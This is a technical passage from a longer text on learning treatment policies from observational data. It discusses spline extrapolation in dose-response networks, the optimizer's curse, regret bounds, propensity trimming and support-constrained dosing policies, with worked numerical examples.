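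Nie and colleagues used the same knots and degree in their experiments, but with truncated powers instead of B-splines. Their last basis function is (t − 2/3)² above 2/3, which is the last B-spline divided by nine. The two forms fill a gap inside the dose range differently, as they do beyond the outer knots. If the last coefficient is zero, the truncated-power form continues the quadratic from the middle third, so a constant weight of 1 stays at 1. That happens to be right, but the data support it no more than they support the B-spline's drop to zero.

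### Empty corners

With two doses, the coefficient for "both high" multiplies (3t₁ − 2)² · (3t₂ − 2)². If the records in that corner go no higher than 0.75 on either dose, this product is at most 0.0039. An error of 0.1 at 0.75 on both doses grows 256-fold, to 25.6, when both doses are at their maximum. With three doses, the error grows 4,096-fold.

Records in a corner also become scarce quickly as doses are added. Schweisthal and colleagues' data on mechanical ventilation contain 5,476 patients. In a group of that size, if each dose had a one-in-ten chance of being in the top third of its range, independently of the others, about 548 patients would be expected to be high on a given dose, 55 on two, 5 on three and fewer than one on four. The number of corners doubles with each added dose, from 4 with two doses to 16 with four.

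Doctors don't choose doses independently either. They may give each of two drugs at full strength but never both at once, because the combination is toxic. The records then cover the full range of each dose, so checking one dose at a time finds no gap. But no patient received high doses of both, so the data don't determine the coefficient for "both high". This is the same problem as the empty cell in the invented hospital, but with continuous variables.

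Schweisthal and colleagues plotted DCNet's predicted surface against the true one for one randomly chosen patient from each of two data sets. When the simulated doctors chose doses evenly across the whole range, DCNet and an ordinary network both came close to the true surface. When doses clustered around each patient's best combination, DCNet was closer than the ordinary network over much of the surface, but its splines gave strongly incorrect predictions where records were sparse. The plots illustrate the problem, but two patients are too few to measure how common or how large such errors are.

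### Tests on a wider range of doses

*Exploring Transformer Backbones for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained several networks on part of a dose range and tested them on all of it. The networks include DRNet, VCNet, a modified VCNet, and TARNet, an older design with separate heads. The table gives their mean squared errors on simulated data.

| Network | Trained and tested on 0–1 | Trained and tested on 0–5 | Trained on 0–1.75, tested on 0–2 | Trained on 0–4, tested on 0–5 |
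|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 0.045 | 0.386 | 0.098 | 0.365 |
| DRNet | 0.042 | 0.387 | 0.089 | 0.365 |
| VCNet | 0.018 | no number | 0.067 | no number |
| VCNet with embeddings | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures for VCNet mainly show a problem of scale, rather than the poor extrapolation they attribute to fixed, hand-made functions of the dose. VCNet returned no number on the range 0–5 even when the training data covered the whole range. Its basis functions were designed for doses between 0 and 1, and at a dose of 5 the function t² equals 25. A head with one hidden layer multiplies two sets of such weights, which can produce terms of 625, and training breaks down. Across the simulated data and two other data sets, VCNet returned a number in only one of nine tests with ranges wider than 0–1. Dividing every dose by the top of its range should avoid the problem.

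The networks with separate heads don't isolate the effect of extrapolation either. TARNet and DRNet did slightly better on 0–5 when training left out the top fifth of the range. Zhang and colleagues explain that these networks treat an unseen dose like the nearest block seen in training, so the error depends on the width of the blocks. Five blocks are already coarse for a range of 0–5, which may hide the error added by the gap.

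On one of the other data sets, leaving out doses below 0.25 raised DRNet's error from 3.3 to 31.5 over the same range of 0–5. The missing doses make up only a twentieth of that range. If doses were evenly spread and the error elsewhere stayed the same, the mean squared error on those doses would have to exceed 500 to account for the increase, so something else probably changed between the two runs.

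VCNet and its modified version can be usefully compared only in the range 0–2, where their errors were 0.067 and 0.012. The reported uncertainty of VCNet's average is 0.052, almost as large as the difference. The gap in the training data is also mild. On a scale from 0 to 1, the data end at 0.875, where the last B-spline function has already reached 0.39, so an error there would grow only 2.6 times by the top of the range, compared with 16 times when the data end at 0.75.

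Zhang and colleagues replaced VCNet's spline basis with an embedding, a learned linear projection of the dose. On the 0–5 range, its error was 0.017 with full training data and 0.018 without the top fifth. The error probably changed so little because every record helps to set the slope of a linear function, so no coefficient depends on the top of the range alone. The result therefore also depends on how well the simulated curve suits that form. Zhang and colleagues call extrapolation an open problem and say that no existing method does well when the gap between training and test doses is large.

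### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) use splines throughout. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its signal by a number, and the hidden units apply a fixed function such as ReLU. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned function, and the units only add up the results. KANs are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. The theorem applies only to inputs between 0 and 1.

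Descriptions of the learned functions differ in a way that matters for extrapolation. Bodner, Tepsich and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, first introduce them as B-splines, which would drop to zero beyond their grid, the interval that the spline covers. The function that they actually define for their own network has a second term:

φ(x) = w₁ · spline(x) + w₂ · SiLU(x).

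SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is about 4.97 at x = 5 and −0.03 at x = −5. Outside the grid, only the SiLU term remains, so the function approaches a straight line with slope w₂ on the right and flattens near zero on the left. Bodner and colleagues note that if most inputs fall outside the grid, a KAN behaves like an ordinary network with SiLU units.

The data within the grid hardly determine w₂, the weight on SiLU. A flexible spline can approximate SiLU closely between −1 and 1, so training can raise w₂ and lower the spline to compensate, leaving the fit almost unchanged. Suppose the true function is φ(x) = x and the network has learned it well on this interval. At x = 2, where the spline contributes nothing, the network predicts 0.88 if w₂ = 0.5 and 3.52 if w₂ = 2. Which prediction it makes depends on the starting values and the course of training.

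Values inside a KAN can also fall outside its grids when the network's input is ordinary. Bodner and colleagues started with a grid from −1 to 1 and found that one layer's outputs, which are the next layer's inputs, often fell outside it. One remedy is to stretch the grid whenever a training input falls outside it, while keeping the shape of the existing spline and the number of control points. Stretching a grid from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10] therefore makes each interval ten times as wide, so the spline can follow less detail.

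Their other remedy is batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If those outputs were normally distributed, about 32 per cent would still fall outside [−1, 1].

Both remedies keep the splines in use during training, but neither provides information about an untried dose. An updated grid follows the training inputs, so a dose above all of them can still fall outside it. If a single extreme record extends the grid, the added section may contain no other data, and its coefficients are then as poorly determined as the last coefficient in VCNet's head.

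## Why a decision rule is drawn to the model's overestimates

A spline coefficient estimated from almost no data does little harm when the network is used only to predict outcomes for doses like those in its records, but it becomes dangerous when a policy compares the predictions for all doses and picks the highest.

Suppose the doctors in the invented hospital had given the high dose to one in a hundred patients over 80, so that 2 of the 1,000 records show this combination. If the model still predicts 60 for these patients when their true mean is 30, the 30-point error adds 0.002 × 30² = 1.8 to its mean squared error. If individual scores vary around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 15, even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 225, so an increase of 1.8 would be easy to miss. But the plug-in policy gives the high dose to all patients over 80, a fifth of the total,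 so the model overestimates the policy's value by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

### How prediction errors become regret

Let V̂(π) be the mean outcome that the model predicts under a policy π, π̂ the plug-in policy and π* the best possible policy. Adding and subtracting the predicted values splits the regret of π̂ into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

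The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the best policy's value, and the last is how much it overestimates the chosen policy's value. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the chosen policy, π̂, has the highest predicted value. Regret is therefore at most the sum of the first and last brackets. With the hospital's original records and the additive model, the three brackets add up to (66 − 66) + (66 − 68) + (68 − 62) = 4 points.

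When a rule picks the policy with the highest predicted value, the model is much more likely to have greatly overestimated the chosen policy than to have greatly underestimated the best one. This is because the model's errors affect which policy is chosen but not which is best. The rule will pick a poor action if the model overrates it by enough, but underrating that action does no harm, because the rule would have rejected it anyway.

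### Ten doses and one bad estimate

Suppose ten doses are equally good, and the model's errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Nine doses are well supported, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The tenth is unsupported, and its error has a standard deviation of 2.

The highest of the nine well-supported predictions is on average 0.15 too high. The rule chooses the tenth dose if the error in its prediction exceeds 0.15, which is 0.074 of that error's standard deviation. This happens with probability 1 − Φ(0.074) = 0.47, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the tenth dose is chosen, its prediction is on average 2φ(0.074)/0.47 = 1.7 too high, where φ is the normal density. Allowing the error in the highest of the nine to vary around 0.15 hardly changes either figure.

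The rule thus picks the unsupported dose almost half of the time, although a random choice would pick it one time in ten. On average, the prediction for the chosen dose is 0.87 too high, compared with 0.15 if the unsupported dose were unavailable. These errors don't cancel as more patients are treated. If the model's errors differ from one kind of patient to the next, the rule selects a high one each time, so the predicted value of the whole policy is also about 0.87 too high.

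Regret is zero in this example because all the doses are equally good. The table shows what happens if the unsupported dose is worse than the others.

| Shortfall of the unsupported dose | How often the rule picks it | Average overestimate when picked | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 14% | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 6% | 4.0 | 0.17 |

The decision rule chooses a worse dose less often, but when it does, the prediction for that dose is further from the truth, because a worse dose needs a larger error to be chosen.

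### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described this kind of selection in 1971 in auctions for oil and gas leases. They hypothesized that the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes this hypothesis and supports it with a mathematical model. Companies' estimates may be right on average for all the tracts they bid on and still be too high for the tracts they win. Economists call this the winner's curse.

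Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, carried the idea over to decision analysis, where one person estimates the value of several options and takes the highest. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let option i have the highest estimate and option j the highest true value, with v for true values and v̂ for estimates. Then

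v̂ᵢ − vᵢ ≥ v̂ᵢ − vⱼ ≥ v̂ⱼ − vⱼ.

The left inequality holds because j is truly the best, and the right one because i has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the last expression is zero on average, and the average disappointment therefore can't be negative.

If all options are equally good and all estimates equally noisy, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce it, but more slowly than first reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a set of faulty simulation results from the original paper. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it revised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. In that case, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

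Errors do less harm to a decision when the options share them. If an analyst overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks better, and the ranking of the plans may not change. In a regression model, neighbouring doses share coefficients, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. But an error in the coefficient for "both drugs high" mainly affects doses in the unsupported corner, so it can change which dose ranks highest.

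Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior estimate, giving noisier estimates less weight. In the ten-dose example, suppose the analyst believes beforehand that the doses' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A well-supported estimate then keeps 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 96 per cent, of its size. The unsupported tenth estimate keeps 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or 6 per cent, so a prediction of 1.7 shrinks to 0.1. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities. The analyst must also know that the tenth estimate is so poor, and a model's own interval may be far too narrow to show this, as it was for the quadratic fitted to three readings.

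### What a restricted rule can guarantee

A plug-in rule that uses this quadratic picks t = 1, because the fitted curve rises over the whole dose range. The predicted outcome there is 3.24, but the true outcome is 0, no better than giving no drug. A rule limited to doses up to 0.4, the highest dose with a reading, picks 0.4, where the predicted and true outcomes are both 0.648. The best dose is 2/3, with an outcome of 1, so the regret is 0.352 for the restricted rule and 1 for the unrestricted one.

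The regret split turns this comparison into a general guarantee. Let S be a set of combinations of covariates and actions that contains at least one action for every case. Suppose the prediction error is at most δ everywhere in S:

|μ̂(t, x) − μ(t, x)| ≤ δ for every (t, x) in S.

Let π̂_S be the policy with the highest predictions among those that stay in S, and π*_S the truly best policy among them. For any policy that stays in S, the predicted value differs from the true value by at most δ, because it averages predictions that are each wrong by at most δ. The regret split, applied within S, then gives

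V(π*_S) − V(π̂_S) ≤ [V(π*_S) − V̂(π*_S)] + [V̂(π̂_S) − V(π̂_S)] ≤ 2δ.

Measured against the best policy of all, the regret is

V(π*) − V(π̂_S) ≤ 2δ + [V(π*) − V(π*_S)].

The bracketed expression is the exclusion term, the benefit the best excluded actions would have added. In the example of three readings, the error up to t = 0.4 is at most 0.021 and the exclusion term is 0.352, so regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.394.

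The factor of 2 is needed. Suppose two actions have true means of 70 and 66.1, and the model underestimates the first by 2 and overestimates the second by 2. It then predicts 68 and 68.1, so the rule picks the second action and loses 3.9 points, just under 2δ.

Enlarging S can only reduce the exclusion term, but it can increase δ. An unrestricted rule has no exclusion term, but its δ covers every extrapolation the model makes. In the original hospital, no patient over 80 had the high dose, so the mean score m that these patients would have on it can't be determined from the records. A rule restricted to observed combinations has an exclusion term of 0.2 × (m − 50) if m exceeds 50, and zero otherwise. Since scores stop at 100, this term is at most 10 points.

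The guarantee also depends on the largest error in S, which may be far above the average. Schweisthal and colleagues define their restricted class by a minimum propensity because they consider predictions unreliable below it. A minimum propensity doesn't by itself give a value for δ, since a model of the wrong form can make large errors even where records are plentiful.

### Why held-out records don't reveal the problem

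Analysts usually check a model on records they kept out of its training. If the hospital holds out 200 of its 1,000 original records, about 40 will belong to patients over 80, all on the low dose. None of them tests the prediction of 60 for the high dose. Cross-validation, which repeats the check with different held-out records, can't test it either, because all the records come from the same doctors.

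The held-out error is an average over the actions that the logging policy chose. The error in a policy's predicted value is a different average,

E[μ̂(π(X), X) − μ(π(X), X)],

taken over the actions that the new policy would choose. The two can be far apart even when the records cover every action, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show with a single dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at dose t₀, then falls to 0 at t = 1. The doses are assigned at random, evenly over the whole range, and there is no limit on the number of records. The model is a straight line through the origin.

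With a peak of 1 at t₀ = 0.99, the fitted slope is (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. The mean squared error is 0.0033, and the line accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The plug-in rule picks t = 1, where the line predicts 0.995 but the actual outcome is 0. A support limit wouldn't prevent this, because every dose is equally common. The error comes from the form of the model, and δ is almost 1 even though the set is fully supported. An analyst who checked only held-out doses above 0.99 would see the error, but the hospital has no records that could show it.

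Some analysts train a second model on separate records and use it to evaluate the policy that the first one chose. This removes the effect of random noise, so in the ten-dose example a fresh estimate of the winning dose would be right on average. But an additive model trained on another sample from the hospital would again predict about 60 for the empty cell. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation, which pulls predictions towards zero to prevent overfitting, can cause the same problem even when the model's form is correct. Regularisation has the most influence where data are sparse, so a rare action with a strongly negative outcome looks better than it is.

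A more accurate evaluation doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that corrections for the winner's curse adjust a policy's reported value but can't help find a better policy when the learned one is ineffective.

Researchers often judge policies by a model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues (2026) examined 55 articles in *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 used the same model used to choose it. Twenty-five defended the result by citing the model's predictive accuracy.

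Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above random assignment. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies of refugee assignment had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent using similar methods. The simulation shows that such figures can arise without any real benefit, but it doesn't show that the published gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the research teams produced new estimates without an outcome model, and Bastani and colleagues accept these estimates as rigorous evidence of a gain.

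### A bound based on the distance between groups

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error of regression-based policy values, and the bound includes a measure of poor overlap. The paper's method, designed for complex actions such as headlines, sorts past actions into K types, learns which type to use for each case, and has the original system generate an action of that type.

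Let P be the distribution of covariates among all cases, Q_c their distribution among cases that received type c, and e_c the model's prediction error for type c. The theorem assumes that

E_P[e_c²] ≤ E_{Q_c}[e_c²] + λ · D(P, Q_c),

where D is a distance between distributions and λ is a constant. In words, the squared error over all cases exceeds the squared error over the cases that received type c by no more than λ times the distance between the two groups. The theorem also requires that outcomes and predictions lie between −B and B, that the model was trained on separate records, and that the policies under comparison are finite in number, say N. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every one of these policies satisfies

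|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ √( Σ_c E_{Q_c}[e_c²] + λ Σ_c D(P, Q_c) ) + B √( 2 log(2N/α) / n ).

Because the bound covers all N policies at once, the regret split limits the plug-in policy's regret among them to twice the right-hand side.

The distance D depends only on covariates, so an analyst can estimate it without outcomes. The constant λ depends on how fast the error can grow away from the data, which can't be learned from the records. In the hospital, a fifth of all patients are over 80, compared with none of the high-dose patients and a third of the low-dose patients. If D is the difference between a dose group's share and the overall share, it is 0.2 for the high dose and 0.133 for the low dose. The additive model's squared error on the high dose is 0 for patients up to age 80 and 30² = 900 for older patients, which averages 180 over all patients. The assumption therefore requires λ to be at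 least 180/0.2 = 900, but an analyst could know this only by already knowing how wrong the model is about the empty cell, high-dose patients over 80.

With λ = 900, the bound's first square-root term is √(180 + 120) = 17.3 points, although the largest actual error among the hospital's three policies is 6. Sampling error adds another 10 points at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is also the same for every policy, including the one that stays within the records and has no error, because the proof counts the error of each type in full whether or not the policy uses it. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer a supported policy over an unsupported one.

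Schweisthal and colleagues use the theorem to justify a penalty that favours types of action that were given to similar mixes of cases, and they restrict the policy separately with a minimum propensity. In tests with simulated rewards for headlines, the penalty raised the average improvement over the original system from 0.006 to 0.048. Sorting headlines into types at random gave 0.040, and the difference from 0.048 was within the margin of error. On a film-recommendation benchmark, the method did about as well without the penalty.

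## Excluding poorly supported people and actions

If a regression model recommends the high dose for patients over 80, a hospital that has never given it to anyone that old can decline, because it has no records against which to check the prediction. A plug-in policy tends to choose actions whose benefits the model overestimates, and the hospital would discover such an error only after these patients had received the dose. A policy limited to well-supported combinations of patient and action chooses only actions for which the hospital already has results. Doctors may also have had good reasons for leaving a gap. Schweisthal and colleagues (2023) note that doctors rarely prescribe some drug combinations, and that a policy should avoid these for safety.

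### Trimming a study population

Statisticians who estimate the average effect of a treatment have long trimmed their data by dropping people with extreme propensity scores. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, replaced informal cut-offs with a rule that minimises variance. Suppose people either get a treatment or don't, e(x) is the propensity score, and outcomes have the same variance σ² in both groups. The lowest achievable variance for the average effect among n recorded people is then σ²/n times the average of

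k(x) = 1 / [e(x)(1 − e(x))].

The value of k is 4 at a propensity of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01. Dropping people with a high k lowers the average k but leaves fewer records.

Suppose the doctors in the invented hospital had given the high dose to one in a hundred patients over 80. The average of k over all 1,000 patients is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 101 = 23.4. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the average effect is 15√(23.4/1,000) = 2.3 points. With only the 800 younger patients, it is 15√(4/800) = 1.1 points. Excluding the older patients roughly halves the standard error, even though it discards a fifth of the records.

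The optimal rule keeps everyone whose k is at most twice the average k of those kept. The factor of 2 arises because the variance is proportional to the sum of k over the people kept, divided by the square of their number. Adding one person to a group of m increases the squared number by a fraction of about 2/m. It increases the sum by the same fraction if that person's k is twice the average. In terms of propensities, the rule keeps people with scores between α and 1 − α, where α solves

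1 / [α(1 − α)] = 2 · E[ k(X) | k(X) ≤ 1 / [α(1 − α)] ].

If nobody's k exceeds twice the overall average, the rule drops no one.

When propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal cut-off is α ≈ 0.10. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), Crump and colleagues computed the optimum for a range of other beta distributions and found that a fixed cut-off of 0.1 was always close to it. The variance with this fixed cut-off was never more than 4 per cent above the minimum, while trimming at the optimal point reduced the variance up to tenfold. A cut-off of 0.01 was sometimes much worse. They therefore proposed the rule of thumb of discarding everyone with a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9.

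The rule uses only covariates and treatments, so analysts can't choose whom to drop by looking at the outcomes. But dropping people changes which population the estimate describes. In the hospital example, the high dose adds 10 points for patients up to age 80. If it lowers the scores of the older 20% from 50 to 30, the average effect over everyone is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The trimmed analysis gives an answer near 10, which is correct for the younger patients but irrelevant to the older ones. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting the effect for the remaining group alongside the imprecise estimate for the full population, and they don't claim that the remaining group is of special interest.

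Other trimming rules change the population too. *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) describes a common rule that removes untreated people whose scores are below the lowest score among the treated, and treated people whose scores are above the highest score among the untreated.

Trimming removes most of the people in a much-studied data set on job training. The trainees had earned $1,530 on average in the year before the programme, while the comparison group, drawn from a national survey, had earned $19,060. Crump and colleagues' rule set the cut-off at 0.066 and kept only 312 of the 2,675 people (129 of the 185 trainees and 183 of the 2,490 survey members). They calculated that this reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000, because the data contained almost no information about how training would affect well-paid people. *Comparing Experimental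 and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) concludes that when overlap is as poor as in these data, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator.

Trimming people becomes harder as the number of possible actions grows. *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) extends the variance rule to several treatment levels, keeping only people who had a reasonable probability of receiving every level. With a continuous dose, hardly anyone would qualify, because doctors seldom use the whole range of doses for one kind of patient. Analysts then have to exclude combinations of patient and dose. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes the non-overlap ratio, the share of the population for whom a given dose has no support. In the hospital's original records, this ratio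 is 0 for the low dose and 0.2 for the high dose.

### A limit on actions

An analyst can drop the 200 oldest patients from a study, but the hospital still has to treat them. A support limit therefore keeps every patient and removes only the actions that are poorly supported for that patient. For example, if few patients over 80 in the data received the high dose, the policy still covers these patients but can give them only the low dose.

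Schweisthal and colleagues (2023) developed a support limit for combinations of doses. Their method first trains DCNet, an outcome model whose spline head covers all the doses jointly. It then estimates the generalised propensity score f(t, x) with a conditional normalising flow.

A normalising flow starts with a simple density, here the standard normal, and reshapes it with an invertible function until it matches the recorded doses. For a single dose, t = g(z, x), where z is standard normal and a neural network determines the shape of g from the covariates. The estimated density is

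f̂(t, x) = φ(z) / |∂g/∂z|,

where φ is the normal density and z is the value that g turns into t. If g(z, x) = 0.5 + 0.1z for some kind of patient, the doses centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density is then 4.0 at a dose of 0.5 but only 0.04 at 0.8.

For two doses, the flow models the first dose given the covariates, then the second given the covariates and the first dose. It can therefore represent combinations that don't occur, such as two drugs that doctors never give together at full strength. Training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded doses, but the resulting estimate may not be reliable where records are scarce.

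The policy then has to solve

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) subject to f̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) ≥ ε̄ for every patient i.

The first expression is the value the outcome model predicts for the policy, and ε̄ is the support threshold. A density has no natural scale, so Schweisthal and colleagues set ε̄ to the 5 per cent quantile of the estimated densities of the dose combinations recorded in the training data. The policy can choose any combination whose estimated density is at least ε̄, a threshold that 95 per cent of doctors' recorded choices meet.

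Using one density threshold for everyone can exclude every dose for the group of patients whose records cover the range best. If doctors spread two doses evenly over the whole range for one small group, the density for that group is 1 everywhere. If they concentrate doses tightly for everyone else, the threshold may be above 1, and every dose for the small group would then be excluded.

### Training a policy under the limit

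Solving this problem from scratch for each new patient would be slow, so Schweisthal and colleagues train a policy network that takes a patient's covariates and outputs a dose combination. Ordinary training can't enforce a constraint directly. They therefore use a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each training patient:

max over π, min over λ: (1/n) Σᵢ { μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) + λᵢ [ f̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) − ε̄ ] }.

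The paper prints a minus sign before λᵢ. This is presumably a misprint, because it would reward doses with little support.

Training alternates between updating the policy network to increase the objective, with the weights λᵢ held fixed, and updating the weights to decrease it. If the support for a patient's dose is below the threshold, the bracket is negative and λᵢ grows until the penalty outweighs the gain in predicted outcome. Once the dose has enough support, λᵢ shrinks towards zero and the dose is chosen mainly for its predicted outcome.

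The procedure can get stuck in a poor solution, so Schweisthal and colleagues ran it five times from random starting values and chose one run using separate validation patients. Those patients have no trained weights λᵢ, so the selection uses a different score:

Σᵢ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) · 1[ f̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) ≥ ε̄ ].

A patient whose dose breaks the limit adds nothing to the score. This works as a penalty only when good outcomes are well above zero, as they were in the experiments. The chosen network then proposes doses for new patients with no further density check, so some of those doses may break the limit.

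Schweisthal and colleagues advise against the common remedy for sparse data of putting more emphasis on rare doses when training the outcome model. They argue that this would reduce accuracy for common doses to improve predictions the policy will never use.

### Results on simulated doses

Measuring regret requires knowing the outcome of every dose, so Schweisthal and colleagues combined real patients' covariates with simulated doses and outcomes. Their ventilation data set has 5,476 patients with 33 covariates each, and their cancer data set has 9,659 patients and two simulated chemotherapy doses. The outcome represents the log-odds of survival, so a regret of 2.5 means that a patient's odds of survival are about a twelfth of what they could be.

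They compared DCNet with a version of VCNet that had a separate spline head for each dose, and with a plain network that took the doses as ordinary inputs. They used each outcome model to train policies with and without the support limit. The table gives the regret of the selected run and the average regret over all five runs.

| Outcome model | Support limit | Ventilation, selected | Ventilation, average | Cancer, selected | Cancer, average |
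|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no | 0.02 | 1.44 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| Plain network | yes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| VCNet | no | 2.13 | 2.49 | 3.64 | 2.47 |
| VCNet | yes | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DCNet | no | 2.81 | 2.07 | 2.52 | 0.94 |
| DCNet | yes | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The simulated doctors' own choices had a regret of 1.21 on the ventilation data and 1.06 on the cancer data. Without the limit, the selected policies based on spline heads had about twice that regret or more. With the limit, they came close to the best possible policy.

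The simulation's formulas explain why the limit mattered so much for the spline heads. Fewer than one in a hundred simulated doses lies in the top third of the range. The last spline coefficient affects only that third, so it depends on a few dozen records at most, and the coefficient for "both doses high" probably depends on none.

Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. On held-out ventilation records, DCNet had a mean squared error of 0.260, barely above the 0.25 due to noise in the simulated outcomes, while the plain network's error was 0.293. Yet without a limit, DCNet's selected policy had a regret of 2.81, compared with only 0.02 for the plain network's.

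### Choosing among runs by predicted outcome

Without a limit, the selected run was worse than the average run in four of the six comparisons. For DCNet on the cancer data, the selected run had a regret of 2.52, while a run picked at random would have had a regret of 0.94 on average. The optimizer's curse explains this, because the run with the highest predicted outcome is often the one whose outcome the model overestimates most. More training runs could make this worse, because there would be more errors to select from.

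The plain network's regret of 0.02 on the ventilation data was the exception, and it owed much to luck, since the average over its five runs was 1.44. Schweisthal and colleagues also repeated the experiment on five different splits of the data, retraining every model. The plain network's selected policies then had an average regret of 1.55 without the limit (standard deviation 0.99) and 0.75 with it (standard deviation 1.52), so results varied widely between splits in both cases.

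The limit still helped the spline heads. VCNet's average regret fell from 2.72 to 0.03 on the ventilation data and from 3.17 to 0.04 on the cancer data, and DCNet's fell from 2.51 to 0.03 on the ventilation data. DCNet was less reliable on the cancer data, where its regret averaged 0.26 over all restarts and splits even with the limit. The original experiment's figure was 0.03, so some runs must have performed poorly.

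### Errors inside the supported region

A support limit can't fix a model that is wrong where data are plentiful. On the cancer data, the limit reduced the plain network's regret only from 1.94 to 1.78, which was still worse than the simulated doctors' regret. On the repeated splits, the network's average regret was 0.83 without the limit and 1.08 with it. Results varied too much between splits to show that the limit did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

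The plain network had trouble learning the effect of the doses among so many gene measurements. Schweisthal and colleagues report that it failed to reproduce the peak of the outcome surface. They also measured each model's squared error over all sufficiently supported doses, including those less common than the doctors' usual choices:

| Outcome model | Ventilation | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.049 | 0.374 |
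| VCNet | 0.558 | 0.406 |
| DCNet | 0.013 | 0.006 |

DCNet was by far the most accurate, which fits its low regret under the limit. VCNet was less accurate than the plain network on both data sets, yet with the limit its regret on the cancer data was 0.06, against 1.78 for the plain network. A policy can do well if the predicted peak is in the right place, even if the predicted height of the surface is wrong. The average error inside the support therefore doesn't show how well a restricted policy will do.

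The simulation provides little evidence for Schweisthal and colleagues' explanation that DCNet outperforms VCNet because it models how doses interact. The interaction term in the simulation's outcome formula is 0.1 times the product of the two squared distances from the best doses, and it never exceeds about 0.04. Real drug interactions can be far stronger, and a head that treats each dose separately might then do worse than VCNet did here.

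### Why these simulations favour exclusion

In both data sets, the dose combination with the best outcome for each patient is also the one the simulated doctors were most likely to choose for such a patient (the mode of the logging density). A policy that ignored outcomes and always copied the doctors' most likely choice would therefore have had zero regret. Any reasonable support limit keeps the best combination, so the exclusion term, the benefit lost by forbidding actions, is zero by design.

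Schweisthal and colleagues defend the design as realistic, since doctors' choices are informed but can still be improved. That may be true of established treatments, but a policy learned from records could help most where current practice is systematically wrong. If doctors routinely gave too little of a drug, the best dose could be one with few records, and the limit would exclude it. These experiments can't show how much benefit would be lost. Exclusion did badly in bandit experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues.

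The patients also needed little personalisation. According to the simulation's formula, the best value of each dose is between 0.20 and 0.25 for every patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schweisthal and colleagues calculated the regret of a perfect decision-maker limited to five evenly spaced values per dose, which was 0.05 on the ventilation data and 0.06 on the cancer data. If those values run from 0 to 1, the best one is 0.25 for everyone, so these are the regrets of giving all patients the same combination. DCNet's regrets of 0.04 and 0.03 are only slightly lower.

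A more complex version of the simulation gave each dose a second cluster of common values, far from the best one. The limit then permits both clusters, so choosing the better one depends on the outcome model. The limit reduced VCNet's regret from 1.89 to 0.13 on the ventilation data, and from 1.73 to 0.03 on the cancer data. DCNet needed the limit less than before, probably because high doses were now common enough for it to learn their effect. Its regret on the cancer data was 0.26 without the limit and 0.01 with it. But the best combination was still the doctors' most likely choice, so this version also doesn't test the harm from excluding good options.

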